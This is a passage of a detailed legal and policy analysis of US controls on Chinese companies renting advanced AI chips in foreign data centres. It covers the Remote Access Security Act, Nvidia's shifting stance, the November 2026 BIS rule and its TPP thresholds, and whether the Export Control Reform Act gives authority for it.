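Congress could grant the power and leave BIS to hold it in reserve, which also answers part of the next objection. Tan reports the argument that the government can use cloud controls only once. If it acts now, the argument goes, it gains a small advantage, loses the threat, and gives Beijing another reason to make its own chips. China might also retaliate. After the United States extended export controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and it controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing. Granting the power without using it would preserve the threat and probably make it more credible.

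Some doubt that the rentals are large enough to justify these risks. INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt an existing leading model but, according to Tan, were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The Tencent deal was more than six times as large, and several renters together may have hundreds of thousands of chips. A general ban would affect many small users to stop a few large ones, but that is more a reason to set a threshold than to reject all controls.

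Companies worry about lost business. Cloud firms have built their compliance systems on nearly twenty years of advice that providing computing power is not an export, and Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* warns that the bill could seriously disrupt them. Providers would have to find out who their customers are and who owns them. To avoid detection, a determined customer could use shell companies, disguise its IP address or split a training run between several data centres. BIS already struggles to enforce controls on hardware. Tan suggests starting with companies on the Entity List and very large renters, and requiring licences only for clusters big enough to train leading models.

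The strongest objection is that customers may leave for Chinese suppliers. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman, opposes several related chip bills and compares them with the satellite rules of the 1990s, which encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. It notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

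Huawei's sales in China are weak evidence about what a data centre in Malaysia would choose. Beijing has been pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and Chinese suppliers have few to spare for export. The danger is greater in the longer term. Industry forecasts show Southeast Asia's market for rented data centre space growing 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. A provider there might decide that a Huawei chip with no American paperwork is good enough. Governments in the region may also resent American rules about who can use data centres on their soil.

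Some analysts would start by collecting information. ChinaTalk argues that because its own estimates are uncertain, the government should require more information from cloud providers, even if it does not obstruct their business. That would cost less than a licensing system and would show whether the rentals are closer to 670,000 H100-equivalents or to several million.

Neither a statute nor a rule guarantees that officials will act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The bill lets BIS control remote access but does not require it to control any particular rental, which is a weakness for people who think the executive branch has been too lenient.

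### How Nvidia's position changed

Nvidia sells chips to the providers that rent to Chinese companies, so it had a direct interest in the outcome. It argued that broad access to American computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. In 2025 it led a successful effort to keep the Gain AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In July 2026 Nvidia warned that action on remote access could have "a material impact on our business", Reuters reported in The Standard.

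By early November Nvidia was asking cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, the Financial Times reported. A company spokesman still maintained that the United States could not win the AI race if the world's infrastructure ran on foreign chips. On 17 November CNBC reported that Nvidia would refuse to sell to customers that rented more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies. It had also warned buyers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them and the company to legal action, according to Mint.

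Nvidia's limit is easy to apply but does not closely match the risk. A provider with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese developers, more than three times as many as in the Tencent deal, but a provider with 1,000 chips could not rent 600 to those developers.

Nvidia was under heavy political pressure by then. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, a claim that China rejects. The board reinstated him eleven days later. On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips would have to use its software for tracking the chips' location. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia also signalled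 that it might support government limits on exports to American adversaries. The timing suggests that it acted mainly because it expected tougher laws, though its new conditions on customers took effect without new legislation.

### The bill in Congress

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, as part of a group of bills about China. That version applied only to items on the Commerce Control List and gave examples of dangerous uses, much as the current Senate text does. The 2024 bill stalled in the Senate.

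Lawler introduced the present bill on 7 April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it two days later, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. In September 2025 Lawler tried and failed to add it to that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets military policy. The House passed it separately on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate the next day. In June Lawler again proposed adding it to the defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. By early December the Senate had not voted on H.R. 2683 or S. 3519.

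Restrictions on remote access have meanwhile advanced in another measure. In July, Senator Jim Banks added the AI Overwatch Act to the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). An earlier House version would have given Congress 30 days to block certain chip export licences (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). After the Nvidia scandal, lawmakers circulated a stricter draft that would ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

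On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act and two other chip measures in the final defence package. Eastland reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The measure would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions, which McCormick backs, to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

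These provisions could differ from the Remote Access Security Act. A ban on Chinese companies' access to named chips would bind the executive branch directly, whereas Lawler's and McCormick's bills would give BIS a continuing power that it could extend to other items or choose not to use. The negotiators expected to publish the final text within days. Both chambers must still pass the package, and the President must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but any separate bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

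## What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 15 November 2026, while the Remote Access Security Act was still awaiting a Senate vote. The rule took effect four days later, when the Federal Register published it. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime.

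The 132-page rule covers more than rented chips. An article in the National Law Review (2026) groups the rule's main changes by the three ways a Chinese company could get advanced computing power that it could not lawfully buy: renting time in a data centre abroad, obtaining chips diverted through a third country, or having a foreign foundry make chips the company designed.

BIS wrote a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the regulations, for the chips and servers in data centres that rent out a lot of computing power to covered companies. It did not declare that every rental is an export and, as WilmerHale points out, did not define "remote access".

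### Section 744.24 step by step

A company needs a licence under section 744.24 when five conditions are all true:

- it exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced chip, a server containing such chips, or the associated software or technology;
- the item is going to a data centre outside the United States;
- that data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", meaning the combined total processing performance of a group of chips;
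- the access goes "to or for" companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country;
- the company making the shipment or transfer knows this at the time.

The rule covers the chips in ECCN 3A090 and the computers in 4A090 and the related ".z" entries. BIS left out high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

The control applies even if the seller and the data centre have no connection with the United States apart from the hardware. A seller also cannot avoid it by building the chip into a foreign machine. Under the de minimis rule, the regulations normally do not cover foreign products with only a little American content. According to Holland & Knight, a company cannot rely on that rule if it has reason to know, "at any point in the chain", that the machine will be put to the restricted use.

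Licence exceptions do not apply unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS will review applications case by case. This policy is formally more lenient than the presumption of denial that BIS applies to direct sales of the most powerful chips to covered companies. BIS might let a Chinese developer rent B200 chips in Japan, even though it would probably not let the developer's Japanese subsidiary buy them. But applicants can infer little about their chances from a case-by-case standard, and BIS has had no time to establish a pattern of decisions.

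### How much computing power the threshold allows

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits the size of the cluster that covered companies can use and not how long they use it. BIS did not translate the figure into hardware, but the National Law Review article did:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
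| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Ninety-five of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers would exceed the limit. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much each year without a licence. However, the older limit applied to chips shipped to a buyer, while the new one applies to what a data centre makes available to covered companies. A provider with 100,000 H100s therefore needs no licence under section 744.24 if its covered customers use only 500.

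The threshold is well below the rentals that journalists have reported. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would total about seven times the threshold if they were B200s.

A customer just under the limit, with 757 H100s, could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 16-bit operations in a year at peak speed. That is roughly a quarter of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights, though real training runs fall short of peak speed.

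BIS appears to add up the access of all covered companies at a data centre. Two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit together, although neither would alone. BIS also adds up "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia could count as a group of 800. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the limit by spreading its servers over several small buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves covered companies from the rest.

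The limit applies per data centre rather than per customer, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers, 3,500 in all, without any of them exceeding it. If the company's engineers then joined the five clusters for one training run, the sites might count as "linked", but the providers might never find out.

The meaning of "access" is also unclear. A cloud provider with 10,000 chips may move a customer's work among all of them without letting the customer use more than 500 at once, and either number could count as the customer's access. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how BIS adds up capacity as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

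### Checking the customer's customers

The licence requirement depends on what an exporter knows, so an exporter might be tempted not to ask who rents from a data centre. To prevent this, BIS specified in a note to section 744.24 what exporters must find out.

An exporter should get information about the data centre's own "know your customer" checks and be able to show it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of the restricted use. The exporter can rebut this presumption only by resolving the doubt before it ships.

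Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells servers to an operator in Japan, which rents them to a start-up in Singapore. The server maker has to ask the operator about the start-up, and the operator has to know who owns it. Few hardware companies have needed to know this much about their buyers' clients.

The checks also go beyond the licence requirement, which depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Beijing company might turn its AI laboratory into a separate Singapore firm, keep 30% of the shares and retain the right to appoint the directors. The Singapore firm arguably has no parent in China, but the exporter would learn of the Beijing company's control and have to decide whether it needs a licence. Holland & Knight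 thinks the note treats control, as well as ownership, as a sign of an ultimate parent, so the cautious choice would be to apply for one.

### Access through another company

A covered company can use a data centre through an intermediary without having an account there. The words "to or for" in the rule cover this access, according to a second article on the rule in the National Law Review (2026). In the simplest case, a broker in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s and passes the access on to a developer in Shanghai.

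BIS interpreted the control more broadly in the preamble. As Holland & Knight quotes it, the control also applies when a customer from outside the D:5 group is training "SI models" for a covered company, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company".

Many ordinary businesses provide models. Suppose an Australian developer rents 5,000 H100s in Japan, trains a model and sells it to a thousand companies, one of which is a carmaker in Shanghai. The developer has provided a model to a D:5 company, but it trained the model for all its customers, and the phrase gives no way to work out how much of the computing power was "for" the carmaker. BIS may have meant only developers that act as fronts for Chinese companies, but the words are not limited to them. A preamble explains a regulation and is not part of it, though an exporter would be unwise to ignore the agency's published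 view.

### What BIS means by "super intelligence"

In this rule, "SI" stands for "super intelligence" and means AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official documents. Agencies do not have to change regulations they had already issued, according to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, so older export rules can keep the term "AI".

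The order's definition of "superintelligence", quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

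Strictly, that definition applies only to the order, but there is no sign that BIS meant anything else. In its press release, BIS used the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the advanced chips already on sale. An exporter should therefore read "SI model" as any AI model, including a shopping assistant, rather than a machine more capable than people.

The new name has caused confusion inside the government too. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used "AI" in December. The order also calls for the President's science adviser to propose a statutory definition, which could be wider or narrower than the present one.

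### The exclusion for recommender systems

A data centre can provide covered companies with computing power above the threshold if the power is only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. Online retailers use these systems to choose which goods to display, and social media companies use them to choose which posts to show. Anyone relying on this exclusion must file a report with BIS.

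The system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and it must not generate new content. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to decide which shoes to show a shopper. It would need a licence to use them for an assistant that answers the shopper's questions in sentences, or to train a language model on the same chips when they aren't ranking shoes.

Providers will have difficulty checking whether the exclusion applies, because they often cannot see what their customers are running. A provider that relies on it will have to monitor its customers more closely or take their word for it.

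### Duties after delivery

BIS designed section 744.24 to apply for as long as a data centre has the chips. If an operator buys chips for permitted customers and later gives covered companies access above the threshold, BIS treats that change as an in-country transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

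The rule is a large change from BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not subject to the regulations. The law firm Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule "materially narrows" that freedom without entirely ending it. For example, a company that rents out ordinary servers to store a Chinese customer's email is in the same position as before.

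A company that ships covered items without a licence must tell recipients that they will need BIS's authorisation for any later change to the restricted use, and must tell them to follow BIS's guidance on knowing their customers. This notice makes it hard for a recipient to claim later that it did not know about the rule.

Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get the licence they need to continue. If they do not get one, they will "face future export restrictions".

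WilmerHale found two problems with this deadline. First, BIS did not identify which prohibition a licence would lift. An operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips ships nothing and does not change how the chips are used, so it is hard to say which part of the regulations it would break. Second, BIS described the services as "significant" computing power without defining "significant", though it seems to have meant the 12 million threshold.

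Comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days to correct the provision before the deadline. Other departments can take up to 30 days to review a licence application, so an operator that applies in late January may not have an answer by then.

Under a separate grace period, goods already in transit on 19 November can generally proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

### The Malaysian data centre again

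The Malaysian company described earlier bought 1,000 H100s and rented all of them to a developer in Beijing. The chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, nearly a third above the threshold. The rule's requirements depend on when the company bought the chips and when the developer became its customer.

If the company orders the chips now and tells the seller about the developer, the seller needs a licence because BIS now requires one for certain destinations, including Malaysia, and because section 744.24 applies. If the company refuses to identify its customers, BIS will presume that the seller knows about the developer.

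If the chips arrived and the rental began in the summer of 2026, the Malaysian company must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue the rental. The seller may also have a problem, because BIS now says that the 2023 headquarters requirement covered sales to data centres whose main user is a covered company.

If the company instead bought the chips for Malaysian customers and the developer signs up in January 2027, the seller has done nothing wrong. The Malaysian company, which may never have dealt with an American agency, has to apply to BIS before it gives the developer access to more than 757 chips.

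The company might offer the developer 757 chips and rent the other 243 to a local university. That would satisfy section 744.24, but the developer would have about 76% of the data centre's computing power, well above the half at which BIS says the older requirement applies. If the company had planned this before it bought the chips, and the seller knew, the seller would have needed a licence. To avoid both controls, the company would have to limit the developer to 500 chips. The one-half test is stricter than the new threshold for data centres with up to about 1,500 H100s, and the new threshold is stricter for larger ones.

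### What the control leaves out

The largest omission is chips located in the United States. A Chinese developer that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia would not need one under section 744.24 to rent 100,000 in Texas. The National Law Review article gives three textual reasons: chips installed in Texas have not left the country, a transfer has to take place within a foreign country, and BIS's note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center".

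One policy argument for omitting American data centres is that American agencies can watch them more easily than foreign ones. BIS's stated concern was also with data centres "in third countries". But the chips do the same work in the United States, and the rule gives Chinese companies a new reason to rent them there if American providers accept them as customers. Those providers are still subject to sanctions and the limits on helping foreign military intelligence.

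Section 744.24 also does not cover use below the threshold, whatever the customer does with the chips, though another control may apply. It does not cover the use of chips too weak for 3A090, such as Nvidia's H20. Customers with no owner, parent or client in Macau or a D:5 country can rent any amount of computing power.

### New licences for five countries

BIS also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customers are. It justified this by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it may add more countries.

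When reviewing an application, BIS will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how much its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. This gives the five governments a reason to cooperate. Days before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

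A seller needs no destination licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but must report to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without applying for each shipment, while its Malaysian competitor has to wait for a decision. The American company still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it serves covered companies above the threshold.

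Law firms differ on whether the rule also adds the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists it as a new destination, with an exception for certain approved organisations. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) names only the five countries, as do Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale.

The UAE requirement is probably an old one that BIS carried over. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that BIS moved the UAE from a restricted country group to a favoured one in July 2026. That move alone would have ended the licence requirement for chips, so BIS kept it through a separate provision. Like the exception Holland & Knight describes, the one in that provision covers UAE government agencies and a list of American companies that includes Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42,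 are also on the list, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). On either account, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any other buyer in the UAE, as it did before November.

The rule also restricts chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled, and BIS has now removed two of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in China, the five countries and some other places. A foundry also needs a licence to hand over such a chip, wherever it is going, unless the designer has BIS's approval or qualifies as "authorized". Holland & Knight warns that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so production for an Israeli company without approval may be interrupted.

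### Who wrote the rule

In the first sentence of its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies do not usually attribute their regulations to other parts of the government. WilmerHale took the statement as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

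The Treasury Secretary's complaint that Commerce had been slow to act against Megaspeed supports that interpretation. BIS's statement distances the bureau from the rule's contents but does not prove that Commerce opposed the rule.

Politics probably affected the rule's timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive three days before the release. But the scandal may not be the main reason the rule exists, because officials could hardly have written 132 pages in three days and law firms had been expecting a rule on remote access for some time.

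The Treasury's role is unusual in law as well as in custom. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does not include the Treasury among the departments that the Secretary of Commerce must consult. A President can still ask the Treasury to draft a rule that Commerce then issues, but BIS has to answer exporters' questions about it, decide on licences and investigate violations. Because BIS reviews applications case by case, the people who run the licensing system will largely determine how strict the rule is in practice.

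### Enforcing it abroad

Most companies the rule affects are outside the United States. Violations carry ECRA's usual penalties, including a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. If BIS counts a rental's price as that value, a provider that went ahead with a deal like the $150 million one Moonshot dropped in Indonesia could face a fine of up to $300 million. Collecting that fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

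The threat to cut off future chips is more practical. A data centre operator has to keep buying new hardware to compete, and BIS can put the operator on the Entity List or notify its suppliers that they need a licence. BIS added a provision for such notices to section 744.24, for use when it sees an unacceptable risk that particular items will end up in the restricted use. It can send a notice to one company or publish it as an amendment that applies to everyone.

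The Commerce Department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Its possible responses include Entity List designations and import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA. Import restrictions would probably have to rely on another law, because ECRA's main powers concern exports.

Violations will be harder to find than to punish, because BIS will depend on records that exporters collect from data centres, which collect them from customers with a reason to hide their owners. A shell company in Singapore with a local director may pass an honest provider's checks. BIS can ask to see the paperwork but may find nothing wrong with it.

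BIS does not appear to have changed the rule by early December, though the pending defence bill could overtake parts of it.

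## Whether the Act supports the November 2026 rule

WilmerHale found it unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has statutory authority for "all aspects" of the November 2026 rule. Some parts are much easier to defend than others. BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give covered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. It also requires one when a data centre abroad switches its existing chips to that use, and when a data centre wants to continue rentals that began before the rule. BIS maintains that a 2023 regulation already covered some of these sales.

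BIS defends the new controls by arguing that they apply to hardware. It did not classify renting computing power as an export. Section 744.24 applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a chip, and the data centre's customers matter only in deciding whether that person needs a licence. WilmerHale says the rule appears to be an attempt to regulate a service as well, and Jones Day writes that BIS now requires licences "based on services provided through the use of items".

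The distinction matters because many of the providers are foreign. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets BIS control activities only if they are carried out by US persons and relate to one of six listed subjects. To control a Malaysian company that rents chips to a Chinese retailer, BIS must use its power over items, which requires an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

### Supplying a data centre that serves covered companies

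BIS has a strong legal basis for requiring a licence for the sale of chips. Sending a server from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport on any reading of ECRA, and Congress gave BIS power over reexports of any item. Congress also told the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of end uses that threaten national security, so it expected licensing to depend partly on what happens after delivery. BIS has long required licences for ordinary equipment going to a missile programme, even though operating the equipment there is not an export.

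A cloud company could object that BIS is using its control over chips to regulate a service that Congress left out of the Act. But any end-use control gives the government some influence over conduct it could not regulate directly. BIS had already used chip controls to influence cloud computing in January 2026, when it made exporters of the H200 to China certify who would have remote access.

The old advisory opinions don't help the objector much. In them, BIS considered whether a cloud provider exports anything to its customer, not whether a manufacturer may ship chips to the provider. Shipping the chips is a separate transaction that clearly involves an export.

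BIS faces some difficulty with chips made abroad because Congress did not define how far US jurisdiction over them reaches, but that uncertainty affects most of the chip controls since 2022. The preamble vaguely extends the rule to data centres whose customers provide AI models to Chinese companies. This is less of a statutory problem because BIS would still be licensing a shipment.

### Changing the use of chips already abroad

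If a data centre already has the chips, BIS must show that taking on covered customers is an in-country transfer, which Congress defined as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. BIS relies on the words "end use" and, according to WilmerHale, considers any change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one to be a transfer.

"End user" would have been a harder basis for the control. The regulations define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and a developer in Beijing does not receive a chip that stays in Malaysia.

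The argument from end use has real support. Congress covered changes that occur without the item moving, and it did not say that the item's owner must change. It also adopted nearly the same definition that BIS had defended in 2016 on the ground that a licence approves a particular use. The definition would accomplish little if a buyer could get chips for weather forecasting and then freely turn them over to a weapons laboratory.

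This part of the rule is also not retroactive in the usual sense. An operator that bought chips in 2024 and signs a large Chinese customer in 2027 needs a licence because of what it does in 2027. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers' duty to warn recipients applies only to transactions on or after the rule's effective date. An operator that bought its chips earlier may therefore receive no warning and not know that it needs a licence.

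The weak point in BIS's argument is its definition of the prohibited use, which depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. Suppose a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a translation model, and a Shanghai company then buys the start-up. The same engineers might keep running the same program on the same chips. BIS would apparently say that the end use had changed, even though only the start-up's owner had changed.

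The threshold causes a similar problem. A data centre may let a Beijing developer use 757 H100s without a licence under section 744.24. If the developer uses one more, BIS can treat all 758 as serving a prohibited use, though the first 757 are doing what they did before.

The advisory opinions carry more weight on this question than on sales, because BIS had told providers for years that renting out computing power was outside the regulations. Congress did not reject that position when it later wrote ECRA. But BIS never decided in those opinions whether a new renter changes a chip's end use, so Congress cannot have approved an answer to that question.

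BIS therefore has a good case when an operator converts a cluster to a new purpose, such as from running a bank's accounts to training a Chinese developer's model. It has a poor case when an operator that has always rented chips to AI developers replaces one developer with another. A court could accept the argument for the first operator and reject it for the second.

### Continuing a rental that began before the rule

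The requirement to license existing rentals has the least support in ECRA. An operator that keeps renting the same chips to the same customer for the same work does not export or reexport them. It also does not make an in-country transfer, which Congress defined as a change in end use or end user.

The Act's general clause about necessary action is better read narrowly, as only helping BIS use powers found elsewhere in the Act. None of those powers covers an unchanged rental, so BIS would need a broader reading of the clause to rely on it for one.

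BIS has a better argument for some data centres. ECRA forbids anyone to use or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If the original sale of the chips broke the 2023 regulation, as BIS now says some sales did, an operator that knows this may need BIS's permission to keep using them. But this argument covers only data centres whose chips were sold unlawfully. It doesn't cover an operator that lawfully bought 100,000 H100s and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese company. That operator is well over the new threshold but far below the one-half share that BIS says triggered the old requirement.

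BIS may have intended the provision only as a warning. An operator that does not get a licence by 17 February 2027 will "face future export restrictions", and BIS does not mention a fine for the rental itself. BIS can lawfully restrict future exports to an operator it considers a security risk, either by notifying suppliers or by using the Entity List. If the provision only warns that BIS will use those powers, ECRA probably supports it.

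However, BIS wrote that such operators "must obtain" a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this duty is in section 744.24(b)(3), so it is part of the regulation and not only the preamble. If BIS tried to fine an operator merely for continuing a rental, with no underlying unlawful sale, the operator would have a strong defence.

### What "for an entity" meant in 2023

Under the Act, BIS can require a licence for chips going to a data centre that will serve Chinese customers, so it could have done so in 2023. The dispute over past sales is mainly about whether the regulation required a licence then.

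The 2023 regulation required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that this requirement "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments where the covered company is the ultimate consignee or end user. On this reading, "for" includes shipments on a covered company's behalf. BIS gives the examples of a covered company that buys the chips, directly or indirectly, and one that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power.

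The first example is fairly ordinary. If a Shanghai company pays a Singapore broker to buy servers, the broker is buying them for the Shanghai company. The second also has some basis when a developer reserves a whole data centre before the chips arrive.

The 50% threshold is much harder to find in the regulation. In 2023, BIS wrote exact limits for a chip's TPP and performance density but no 50% test. The passages that Holland & Knight quotes also do not explain over what period a seller should measure the share. They refer to "an entity of concern" in the singular, so two unrelated Chinese companies with 30% each would apparently not meet the test, but BIS adds their use together under section 744.24.

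The test also has odd results. It has no minimum size, so it would cover a Japanese firm that bought a single server with eight H100s to let a Shanghai customer use five of them. Section 744.24 excludes recommender systems, which BIS says do not pose the same threat to national security, but the exclusion seems not to apply to the older requirement. On BIS's reading, a seller has needed a licence since 2023 to supply a data centre that a Chinese retailer used mainly to rank products.

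BIS's conduct after 2023 suggests that it did not read the regulation as requiring a licence for every sale to a data centre with one main Chinese user. If it had, it could have reminded sellers of that requirement in May 2025. Instead, it told them to treat Chinese AI training at a cloud provider as a warning sign of possible weapons or military intelligence work. A year later it confirmed that sales to covered companies needed a licence, but did not mention renters. It also let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they had.

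Outsiders did not read it this way either. In October 2023, Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) described similar "to or for" wording in the foreign direct product rule as a way to stop companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. It did not mention customers of independent cloud providers. After the new rule came out, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concluded that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, who welcomed the rule, said that China had been exploiting loopholes "for years". Calling them loopholes implies that the law did not prohibit them, though his remark is political and covers more than rentals.

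Companies that sold the most powerful chips after January 2025 may have a further defence. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for those chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites section 742.6 for the control that existed before November 2026. BIS's explanation concerns the words of section 744.23, so a company that sold H100s in 2026 could argue that BIS is interpreting a sentence that did not apply to its sale. BIS would reply that it had confirmed in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement remained in force.

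Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data centre projects "significant but contestable". The law firm Sheppard, which wrote the National Law Review article that called BIS's reading retroactive, more bluntly described that reading as "regulatory prestidigitation". Sheppard left its full argument to a second article.

### The choice facing companies told to disclose

BIS says that companies that broke the 2023 requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", a report to its enforcement office. Disclosure ordinarily helps a company get a lower penalty. Since September 2024, BIS has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation as a reason for a harsher penalty, according to Mondaq's *BIS, OFAC Issue New Rules On Voluntary Self-Disclosures, Penalty Determinations, Recordkeeping* (2024).

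The company that sold 1,000 H100s to the Malaysian data centre, knowing that a Beijing developer had reserved them all, faces a risk whether or not it discloses the sale. If it does, it gives BIS evidence of conduct that the company's lawyers may have approved at the time. If it stays silent because it believes BIS is wrong, BIS may count that decision against it. The government generally has five years to seek a civil fine, so it could seek one for a sale made in late 2023 until late 2028.

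The data centre also has a problem, because it now has reason to believe that somebody sold its chips unlawfully. Under the 2024 changes, anyone, not only the seller, can notify BIS of a violation and ask for permission to keep dealing with the items. But an operator that asks must describe its Chinese customers to the agency that will decide whether it may keep serving them.

A company facing a penalty may argue that it lacked fair notice. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fine because the EPA's rules had not made its interpretation clear enough for the company to know what it had to do. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of its own overtime regulations. Drug companies had long treated their sales staff as exempt from overtime pay, and the department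 had never objected. The Court thought it unfair to impose heavy liability for conduct before the department announced its view.

A chip seller's position is similar, though BIS was silent for three years rather than decades. A seller could also cite the advisory opinions as evidence that BIS had given the industry the opposite guidance. Nvidia did ask data centre operators to observe a limit close to one half, but only in November 2026, shortly before the rule and three years after the regulation.

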